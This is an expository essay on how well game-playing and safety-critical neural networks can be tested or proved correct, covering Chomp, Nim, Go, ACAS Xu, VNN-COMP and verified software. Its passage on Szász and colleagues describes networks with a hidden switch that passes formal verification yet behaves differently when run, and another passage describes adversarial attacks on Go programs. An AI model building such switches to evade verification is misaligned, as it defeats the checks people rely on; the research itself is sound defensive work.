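In Chomp, the players start with a rectangular grid of squares. They take turns choosing a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The square in the top left corner is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

On a square board, the first player has a simple way to win. They take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. They then answer each of the opponent's moves in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. In the nine-by-nine and ten-by-ten games that Kong and colleagues show, a player trained with standard AlphaZero uses exactly this method.

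There is no such trick on a board one column wider. The first player can still win on both boards that Kong and colleagues tested, but the program usually made a mistake immediately. The table below counts only winning positions, because a lost position has no right move.

| Board and training | Moves that kept the win | Games without a mistake | Random positions played correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
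| 9 × 10, standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| 9 × 10, with the solver's help | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| 10 × 11, standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| 10 × 11, with the solver's help | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

Showing the network the last three positions instead of only the current one did not help.

On the larger board, the program trained with the solver's help made no mistakes in 60 complete games. The first player started each game in a won position and never gave it up, so the games tested 793 winning moves by the first player but no decision by the second that could have changed the result. When Kong and colleagues used random moves to generate other positions, the program got six out of 35 wrong, so it plays like someone who has only a weak solution.

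On the smaller board, the difference between the samples is reversed. The program played all 34 random positions correctly but made mistakes in 26 of its 60 games. This is less surprising than it looks, because a player who makes a mistake in one position out of twenty has about a one-in-six chance of playing 34 correctly.

### Why self-play has trouble with Nim

Unlike Chomp on an uneven board, Nim has a known simple strategy, yet training can still fail on it. Players take any number of objects from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last object wins. Writing each heap's size in binary and counting the 1s in each column shows who is winning. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even on each turn.

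With heaps of one, two and three objects, for instance, the binary numbers are 01, 10 and 11. Each column contains two 1s, so the player to move loses.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps start with 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With five heaps (3,840 positions), the value output learned to tell winning positions from losing ones about 90 per cent of the time. With six heaps (46,080 positions), accuracy was a little over 60 per cent. With seven heaps (645,120 positions), it stayed close to 50 per cent, the level of chance, and the policy output chose winning moves hardly more often than a random player would.

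The obstacle is *parity*, whether a number is even or odd. If part of a chess board is covered and White has an extra queen on the visible part, White is probably winning. A network can learn many such partial clues and add them together. In Nim, a hidden heap can make the position won or lost whatever the other heaps are, so the visible heaps give no clue to who is winning. A network that has learned most of the rule therefore does no better than one that has learned none of it.

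Training by self-play makes the problem worse. The value output is trained on game results, but early in training the players make so many mistakes that the results are weak evidence of who was winning mid-game. Earlier experiments by Zhou and Riis found that a modest proportion of wrong labels can reduce a network's accuracy on parity to chance level. Without good value estimates, the search produces poor moves, which lead to more misleading results.

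Kong and colleagues measured this kind of mislabelling in their own games. In 14.4 per cent of the Connect Four positions that the solver counted as lost, the player who should have lost went on to win. Training on such a game would teach the network that the position was good.

None of this means that a network cannot represent the rule. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the expression

max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

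is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Garrido Merchán's Nim network uses this expression to compare the columns. So a short explanation of perfect play can exist, and fit easily into a network, without self-play ever finding it. Zhou and Riis used fairly small networks and searches of 50 to 100 simulated lines per move, and more computing power might push the difficulty up to larger boards. They report that adjusting the settings made little difference.

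### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an *expert* if it makes an optimal move in every position that can arise. These correspond to following a weak solution and a strong solution, respectively. Zhou and Riis illustrate how much the two can differ with a Nim game of one heap of two objects and a hundred heaps of one.

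The first player wins by taking both objects from the heap of two. That leaves a hundred single objects, and because every move then takes one of them, the first player gets the last. A champion at this game has to know only one move. An expert also has to handle positions where the heap of two is still there and some of the single objects are gone. The right move is then to take both objects from the heap of two if the number of single objects left is even, and one object from it if the number is odd, so an expert, unlike a champion, must be able to work out parity.

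We cannot tell which kind of player we have from its results against other players alone. The six-heap program kept getting stronger relative to its earlier versions, although its value output was right only a little more than 60 per cent of the time.

Chess is unsolved, but in some positions one side can force checkmate, so we know the value of those positions for certain. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, on a few of them. In one, White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy output gave the right first move a probability of 16.5 per cent and another move 35.9 per cent. Leela examined more than a million positions without finding the win. Zhou and Riis say that a conventional alpha-beta search would typically find it almost instantly.

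They also built a chess position out of pawns that works like a small game of Nim. The policy output gave 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one, but the search corrected this after looking at a handful of positions. These are chosen examples, so they don't measure how often Leela goes wrong. They show that the search corrects some of the network's errors but not others, so testing the network alone can give different results from testing the whole program.

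### What a sample can show

Suppose a player makes a mistake in a fraction p of all positions, and we test it on n positions chosen at random. The chance of seeing no mistakes is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If we test 10,000 positions and find no mistakes, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is below the level at which this chance would be 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent. (A convenient approximation is 3/n.)

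A flawless test on 10,000 random Connect Four positions is still compatible with an error rate of almost 0.03 per cent, which would mean about 1.36 billion mistakes across the game's 4.5 trillion positions.

Those mistakes could occur in all the positions that matter most in a real game. Takizawa's weak proof for Connect Four covers only one position in 47,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably include none of the positions in the proof. A player that always opens in the wrong column could pass the test and still lose every game in which it moves first.

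Testing complete games has the opposite weakness. It leaves out nearly all the positions that good players don't reach, as the tic-tac-toe and Chomp results show. In either case, the bound applies only to positions chosen in the same way as the sample, so it may not hold against an opponent who is looking for a mistake.

More testing lowers the bound, but slowly. If a player goes wrong in exactly one position, the chance that a random sample without repeats includes that position equals the share of positions tested. We would have to test 95 per cent of the positions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the error.

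Samples are much better at showing that a player is bad than that it is good. Zhou and Riis estimated the accuracy of their six-heap and seven-heap programs from 10,000 random positions, which is enough to measure it to within about one percentage point. For the seven-heap program, this sample is enough to show that it has not learned Nim, even though the other 635,120 positions were not tested.

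### Go, where there is no oracle

Full-size Go has not been solved, so no one can mark a Go program's moves as right or wrong in general. But a program that loses one game as Black and another as White must have made a mistake in at least one of them, because in any two-player game of the kind considered here, at least one side can avoid losing from the starting position.

Grupen and colleagues describe 2022 work by Tony Wang and others in which simple adversarial moves made a professional-level Go program lose. Amateur players can easily counter the same moves. Zhou and Riis name the open-source program KataGo as vulnerable to such attacks.

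These attacks work like Grupen and colleagues' search for badly evaluated Connect Four positions. Self-play trains a program on the positions that its own style of play produces, and an opponent with a different aim can lead it into other positions. Even a very good average result against ordinary opponents does not measure this risk.

A successful attack disproves the guarantee claim for that program without anyone having to solve Go, but a failed attack proves much less because a different one might succeed. Zhou and Riis also cite experiments by Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues, who made small changes to Go positions that kept the best move the same but sometimes led KataGo to choose a worse one.

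## Proving properties of networks whose inputs cannot be listed

Checking every possible input works for a tic-tac-toe network, but not for one whose inputs are measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft. Five inputs, each stored as a 32-bit number, have up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, which is roughly three thousand times the number of legal chess positions. If we treat distances and angles as continuous quantities, there are infinitely many combinations.

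If a network's inputs cannot be listed, a proof can still cover all of them by dealing with whole ranges at once. Someone first writes a specification, which gives a range for each input and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout those ranges. A program called a *verifier* then looks for a counterexample, an input within the ranges whose outputs break the condition. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds.

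### Bounds and case splits

Most of the networks that people verify consist of *rectifiers*, or ReLUs, the same kind of unit as in Garrido Merchán's networks. Such a unit turns its total input z into

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. The network divides its input space into regions, one for each pattern of on and off units that can occur, and is linear within each region. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ patterns.

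Checking a condition within one region is easy, but there may be far too many regions to check one by one. Verifiers therefore calculate bounds, which can check the condition for many regions at once. If the bounds are too loose, the verifiers split the problem into cases.

Take a network with one input and two units,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

and suppose we want to prove that f(x) is at most 1 whenever x is between 0 and 2.

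The method that takes the least computation gives each quantity a lowest and a highest value. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but don't prove the property. The difference could reach 2 only if the first unit output 2 while the second output 0, which would require x to be both 2 and no more than 1. The calculation doesn't rule this out because it ignores that both units receive the same x.

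Now split the range at x = 1, where the second unit turns on.

- From 0 to 1, the second unit is off, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- From 1 to 2, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

This proves the property. The split helps because f is linear on each half, so the verifier can cancel the two x's before putting in any numbers. If it still used interval bounds for x between 1 and 2, it would again get an upper bound of 2. Cutting that range into pieces of width w would give a bound of 1 + w, so proving that f(x) is at most 1.01 would take a hundred pieces, and no number of pieces would prove that it is at most 1.

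Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1 over the whole range. A verifier can find this bound in one step if it bounds each unit by a linear expression in x instead of by two numbers. Larger networks usually need both linear bounds and splits.

No known method is fast for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof uses units equivalent to the function f, which works as an "or". If x is the sum of several inputs that are each 0 or 1, f(x) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The proof uses these units to turn any logic puzzle of a standard kind into a network, so that finding a counterexample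 would solve the puzzle.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had trained 45 networks to replace a large table of advice. The system selects a network based on the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and on the previous advice. Each network receives the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five options ("clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

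Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Earlier verifiers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the *simplex method*, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It uses separate variables for each unit's value before and after the ReLU, and at first doesn't require the second to equal the ReLU of the first. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time. A repair may cause a mismatch elsewhere, so the program continues until it has removed them all, which gives a counterexample, or shown that none exists. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. Meanwhile it keeps tightening the bounds on the variables, which may show that a unit can only be on or only be off. After splits on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined whether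 each of the others was on or off.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed level | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two sets of conditions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
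| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |
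| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | Each proved for 1 network | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

Before this, developers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that these tests could not rule out errors between the points tested. If the arithmetic can be trusted, property 1 holds without exception for the 41 networks.

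The two properties were false for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. For property 2, the mistake was in the specification. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

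Reluplex can also test whether small changes to the input would alter the advice. At one of five points tested, changing each input by up to 0.05 could alter it, but changing each by up to 0.025 could not. Such a proof covers only inputs close to one point. To cover every point, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network with slightly different inputs, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

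### What a list of properties leaves out

A network can satisfy every property on a list and still choose badly. Properties 3 and 4 rule out "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, but they allow a turn in either direction. A network that always turned left would satisfy both, even where turning left led to a collision. Property 5 would rule out this behaviour, but it applies to only one region and one network.

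Garrido Merchán's king-and-queen network, for example, never gave its queen away but seldom won.

A proved property is therefore usually weaker than either the guarantee claim or the move claim, because it rules out only certain outputs in certain situations. To establish the guarantee claim, the specification would have to rule out every bad choice, and somebody would need to know which choices are bad. In a solved game, the values provide this information. For the aircraft networks, the nearest equivalent is the original table, but the ten properties do not require the networks to agree with it everywhere.

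The properties also concern one decision at a time, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of decisions, because each turn changes the inputs to the next decision. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice would prevent collisions. In the report of a related competition, Sasaki (2026) distinguishes between *open-loop* specifications, which concern only the network, and the *closed-loop* behaviour of the whole system it controls.

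Some open-loop problems come close to closed-loop ones. In one set, cersyve, a network marks certain states of a machine as safe. The verifier must prove that all these states satisfy the safety constraints and that the controller never takes the machine out of them. The safe states play the same role as the set of positions in a weak solution. The proof covers every state within fixed limits, so it does not depend on a choice of test points. But the machines are simple enough that two to six numbers describe their state. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are correct, because they are built into the network being checked.

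### Where the verification competition stands

Cersyve is one of 25 sets of problems in the latest results of VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers held annually since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven programs performed.

The aircraft networks are now among the easier problems. The organisers tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on one network, for a total of 186 cases, and allowed 116 seconds for each case. Three programs settled every case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The time limits add up to six hours, whereas the Reluplex times in the table above add up to about ten days, not counting the cases that timed out. Better hardware explains some of the difference, since the competitors used graphics processors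 or machines with 64 virtual processors.

The most successful programs, including the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, have converged on the same approach. They calculate linear bounds on a graphics processor, and if these are too loose, they split the problem and calculate new bounds for each part.

The competition includes much larger networks, but the questions about them are usually narrower. For one with 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training), the verifier has to show that small changes to a given picture will not change how the network classifies it. In some cases, only a single pixel is allowed to change. α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 problems of this general kind, on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The competition also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic design with modern language models. Because transformers are hard to verify, the team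 that proposed them used only two or three layers, and each has fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Verifiers can also have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. If a verifier wrongly reports a proof and no other verifier finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed.

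Two sets of problems help test verifiers, the programs that try to prove such properties. One consists of a hundred logic puzzles with known answers, turned into networks. The other contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

The competition also shows that treating a failed search as a proof can give wrong answers. A program called SobolBox samples inputs, adjusts them to look for violations, and reports that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer calls such reports "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, α,β-CROWN, the winner, reported that 433 properties were true and 647 false. SobolBox reported that 795 were true, so at least 362 of its reports conflict with α,β-CROWN's. On the logic puzzles, SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

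According to VNN-COMP's website, the seventh competition was due in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) said that the organisers would present the results there. No full report on the results seems to have appeared yet.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

The proof about f(x) treats x as a real number, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

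For example, the usual 64-bit format has room for 53 significant binary digits, which is not quite enough for 2⁵³ + 1. If the computer rounds down, it stores this number as 2⁵³. Working from left to right,

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

Computers often divide a long sum among many processors, and the order of the additions may change from one run to the next. The same network can then give slightly different outputs for the same input.

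*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this example to explain why a correct proof may not apply to a running network. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if every property it reports as true holds for the network when computed with exact real numbers. It is *practically sound* if those properties also hold for every result the running network could produce. The paper proves that the usual ways of calculating bounds can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

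They also built networks that exploit the difference through a hidden switch, which responds to the precision or order of the computer's arithmetic. In exact arithmetic the network behaves properly, so the verifier's proof is correct. On a computer whose arithmetic triggers the switch, the network behaves differently. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

Szász and colleagues also describe two related attacks from 2021. Zombori and others exploited rounding inside the verifier, which led it to wrong conclusions even about the exact network. Jia and Rinard's attack depends on the verifier and the running network using different levels of precision.

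A network can have this problem without a hidden switch. Szász and colleagues cite recent work in which changing only the order of operations made a network misclassify an input. At VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once allowing a difference of one millionth. This changed the number of wrong answers attributed to SobolBox from 55 to 437.

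Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the running network would still round. Szász and colleagues argue that a proof must account for the computer that will run the network. If the order of operations is known and fixed, a verifier can calculate intervals in the same order and allow for rounding at each step. If the order can vary, the proof must cover every possible order, which takes much more computation.

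They mention *fixed-point arithmetic* as a promising alternative. It represents every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, such as a thousandth. Sums are then the same in any order, provided they do not become too large to store, and the rounding error has a known limit.

Errors inside the verifier need a separate fix. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and goes back to the original equations if the error is too large, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee a correct result. One solution, as with endgame tables, is to check the result with a simpler program, which requires the verifier to write out a proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

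### Proof and explanation

Reluplex used 1.5 million case splits to prove property 1 for the 41 networks. Someone who read every split would know that the property was true, but probably not why the networks behave as they do. A list of a network's outputs or linear regions is no better as an explanation.

The proofs about f(x) suggest one way to measure understanding. A single interval calculation is short but gives an upper bound of 2. Using a hundred intervals between 1 and 2 lowers the bound to 1.01. But if we notice that the second unit cancels any further increase in the first, we can prove a bound of exactly 1 in one line. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies this trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. If understanding how a network works lets us write a shorter proof without loosening the bound, that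 is some evidence that the understanding is correct.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a related test for *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained networks. Here, an explanation is an estimate of a network's accuracy based on reasoning about its structure, not on testing it on examples. ARC compares these estimates with those that random testing would produce using the same amount of computation.

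ARC also has a stricter test, called *surprise accounting*. It counts the facts about the network that someone writing an explanation has to look up because they cannot deduce them. The answer to a yes-or-no question usually counts as one bit. Any unexplained difference between the estimated and actual accuracy adds to the total. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select that network in training.

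The smallest network that ARC discusses has ten parameters. It receives two numbers and has to give the position of the second largest, which is simply the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 times. Its input space has six linear regions, and the explanation goes through them:

1. Checking whether each parameter is positive or negative, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size, takes 14 bits. This is enough to work out the general form of the network's output.
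2. In four regions, the network weights one of the two numbers more heavily. Checking which one takes 4 bits and shows that the answer is always right there.
3. In the other two regions, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,000. Checking this takes 22 bits and accounts for the error rate.

The total is about 40 bits, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The explanation also shows how to build a perfect version by hand. Given numbers a and b, this version outputs b − a and a − b, and the larger output shows which number is smaller.

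This explanation is close to a list of cases, which is acceptable only because there are so few. The number of regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth, so an explanation that checked them all would soon need more bits than the parameters do, and it would also take more computation than random testing.

For a network with 32 parameters, which finds the second largest of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every case. ARC believes it more or less understands this network. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and picks the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Researchers found that one of its 16 hidden units tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another records how much the latest number raised that maximum.

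They could describe five of the units in this way, but most of the others have too many connections to separate. They learned enough to design by hand a larger network that is 99 per cent accurate, but they could not use what they learned to estimate the original network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does. ARC has published this problem as a challenge and says that solving it would be a major breakthrough. Each of the aircraft networks has about thirty times as many parameters as the original network.

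## What happens when solved or verified systems are put into service

The aircraft networks in the previous section belong to a family of collision-avoidance systems called ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed. The version for airliners uses a table of scores instead of networks. Its designers produced the table by solving a mathematical model of two aircraft meeting, much as Kaneko and Yamashita solved the small version of 2048. The rules of 2048 specify how tiles move and appear, but the designers of ACAS X had to estimate how pilots and aircraft behave.

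### A solved model of two aircraft

Large passenger aircraft carry an older system, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It uses a large set of hand-written rules that assume pilots respond in a particular way. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one pilot to climb and the other to descend, but the first followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos point out in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that TCAS could have prevented the collision by recognising that the first pilot was descending and telling the second to climb.

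For ACAS X, the designers described an encounter as a *Markov decision process*. This has four parts:

- a set of states, which here include the positions and speeds of the two aircraft
- the actions available in each state, which here are the possible advisories (instructions to the pilot), including none at all
- the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action
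- a cost or reward for each step.

The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a state has to contain everything relevant about the past, just like a position in a game.

Heights and speeds vary continuously, so the designers divided them into a grid. They gave a near mid-air collision a very large cost and an advisory a small one, with extra costs for reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The lowest expected cost from state s is

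J(s) = the smallest value, over all advisories a, of c(s, a) + the average of J(s′),

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost and the average is over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. This method is called *dynamic programming*, and it is backward induction with chance. It took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB, although the model allows more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe.

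In flight, the system takes sensor readings every second, estimates from them how likely the aircraft are to be in each state, and uses that estimate to look up the best advisory in the table.

The solution depends on the penalties assigned to advisories and collisions as well as on the probabilities. In an invented example, an advisory reduces the chance of a collision from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the penalty is 1 for an advisory and 1,000 for a collision, the expected penalty is 0.5 without the advisory and 1.1 with it. The optimal choice is then to give no advisory, although giving one is safer. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000, the expected penalties are 5 and 2, and the optimal choice is to give the advisory.

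The designers deliberately set a low penalty for silence relative to a collision, because pilots may stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. In simulated encounters, 9.0 per cent of the near-collisions that would have happened without any system still happened with TCAS, compared with 4.8 per cent with ACAS X. ACAS X also issued 40 per cent fewer alerts overall.

It did worse when aircraft approached parallel runways, issuing over a third more advisories than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the designers had not included these approaches in the model. Aircraft flying side by side towards neighbouring runways are close together on purpose, but a system given only their positions and speeds cannot detect that.

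In 2015 the FAA planned for ACAS X to enter service in about 2020. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (May 2026) describes it as a system that advises pilots on climbing and descending. The comparisons described next used versions from 2014 and 2015, when the designers were still changing the system, so their problem counts do not apply to later versions.

### Comparing the table with a proof

An optimal table has the lowest expected cost, but that does not guarantee the outcome of any particular encounter. For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to determine when a pilot could rely on the table's advice. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

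*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) puts the number of cases at half a trillion or more, too many for a direct proof that the whole system is safe. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of situations in which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near-collision.

Suppose the system tells a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The lowest path that obeys this instruction curves while the aircraft changes its vertical speed, then climbs in a straight line at exactly 1,500 feet per minute. An imaginary disc 1,000 feet across and 200 feet thick, centred on the aircraft, moves along this path. An intruder that stays below the region the disc passes through is safe, because the real aircraft will be on this path or above it. A formula for the edge of that region therefore covers every path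 the pilot might take while obeying the instruction.

The proof that the formulas are correct uses a *hybrid model*, which combines equations for continuous motion with separate decisions, such as a change of advisory. The theorem has the same form as the guarantee from a weak solution. If the aircraft start in a safe region, and the system issues a new advisory only when that advisory is also safe, a near-collision will never happen. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive such regions automatically.

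Finally, they compared the safe regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values. If the pilot took three seconds to react, the advice failed the safety condition at about 15.2 billion of these combinations (2.3 per cent) where a different advisory would have met it. If the pilot reacted immediately, the figure was 2.4 per cent.

The remaining 97.7 per cent are not all safe, because they include points where no advisory met the condition. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*, an earlier paper by the same team, counts the two kinds of failure separately for a smaller set of 4,461,600 head-on encounters. The advice failed the condition in 44,306 of them, or about 1 per cent. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to work, and in the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

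In one case that Jeannin and colleagues describe, the table's advice creates the danger. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet above the pilot, and the aircraft are closing at 180 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 50 feet per second, and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they will meet horizontally after about 22 seconds. By then, each will have moved 1,111 feet vertically, so the pilot will pass about 1,020 feet above the intruder.

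But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once still climbs another 155 feet before levelling off. The intruder descends to 89 feet above the pilot's original height, so the aircraft pass only about 66 feet apart.

### Why optimal advice can be unsafe

The developers traced this case mainly to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet. Dynamic programming finds the best advice for the model it is given, so it cannot correct this kind of error.

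A grid also leaves gaps between its points, where ACAS X interpolates the scores. An advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point can be the best in between. Suppose the costs at two neighbouring points are as follows.

| Advisory | Cost at the first point | Cost halfway | Cost at the second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Descend | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Level off | 4 | 4 | 4 |

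The system advises climbing at the first grid point and descending at the second, but levelling off halfway between them. Levelling off there may not be safe, even if the advice at both points is. Jeannin and colleagues had checked every grid point, but they still needed a method for checking the spaces between them.

The optimal advice also depends on what the model assumes about pilots. In a simplified version of the model, Kochenderfer and colleagues assumed that a pilot always takes exactly five seconds to react. The optimal table then gives no advice in the last five seconds before a possible collision, because it would come too late to help. With advice in those seconds, a real pilot who reacts in two seconds might have avoided the collision. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that advice designed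 for a perfectly predictable pilot can become less safe when real pilots behave differently. ACAS X therefore allows for a range of reaction times, each with its own probability.

Even so, the table minimises an average rather than the worst case that the proof covers. In another of the examples, a pilot climbs faster during the three seconds before reacting to a "do not climb" advisory, and the aircraft pass about 82 feet apart. This may be too unlikely under the model to justify a different advisory, but the theorem has to allow for it.

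Many of the 15 billion conflicts are less serious than they sound, because the first proof required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X often starts with mild advice, or none, and strengthens it later if necessary. When the researchers extended the proof to allow a later correction, the number of conflicts fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and closely the pilot followed the advice. Some of these may also be false alarms, since failing the safety condition does not mean a collision will happen.

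In their proof, Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the sensors were perfect, that neither aircraft turned, and that the intruder kept climbing or descending at the same rate. They checked only the main table, not the adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground or when the other aircraft has a similar system. The 2021 paper on collision-avoidance games drops the assumption of a passive intruder and treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes independent decisions and may make matters worse, perhaps out of confusion.

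### Faults in verified software

With ACAS X, the researchers proved properties of an ideal set of rules and then compared the real table with it. Some software projects go further and prove that the program itself meets its specification. This leaves less room for error, but the program still runs on a computer and communicates with other programs that nobody has verified.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 faults in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data. The *protocol*, the rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages arrive late or machines fail, is notoriously hard to get right.

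| Where the fault was | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server removed its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between would lose data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true at that point |
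| Protocols | 0 | – |

Researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified systems' protocols and found none, although unverified systems often have such mistakes. The proofs seem to have worked very well for the parts they covered. Most of the faults the researchers found were in the thin layer of code between the verified program and its surroundings, where the developers had made assumptions about how those surroundings behave. For example, one of Chapar's protocols assumed a reliable network, but the code used a type of connection that can deliver a message twice, and the second copy could overwrite newer data with older data.

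One of the 11 faults occurred in code generated from a verified program. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of one kind of memory and crashed while listing the requests the first had missed. The verified logic was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory the program would need.

The other specification fault was in IronFleet. A user who sends a request twice because the network is slow usually wants the server to carry it out only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove the protection, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew about the omission and did not consider this protection part of the property they had set out to prove. A user who relied on the proof to guarantee this protection would still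 have been mistaken.

These were research prototypes, and 16 faults in three systems are too few to estimate general fault rates. But CompCert shows a similar pattern. It is a compiler that translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor, and it comes with a formal proof that most of its translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011 researchers published the results of testing eleven compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They did not know what these programs should output, so they compiled each one with several compilers and looked for differences in the output, as one might compare independent endgame tables.

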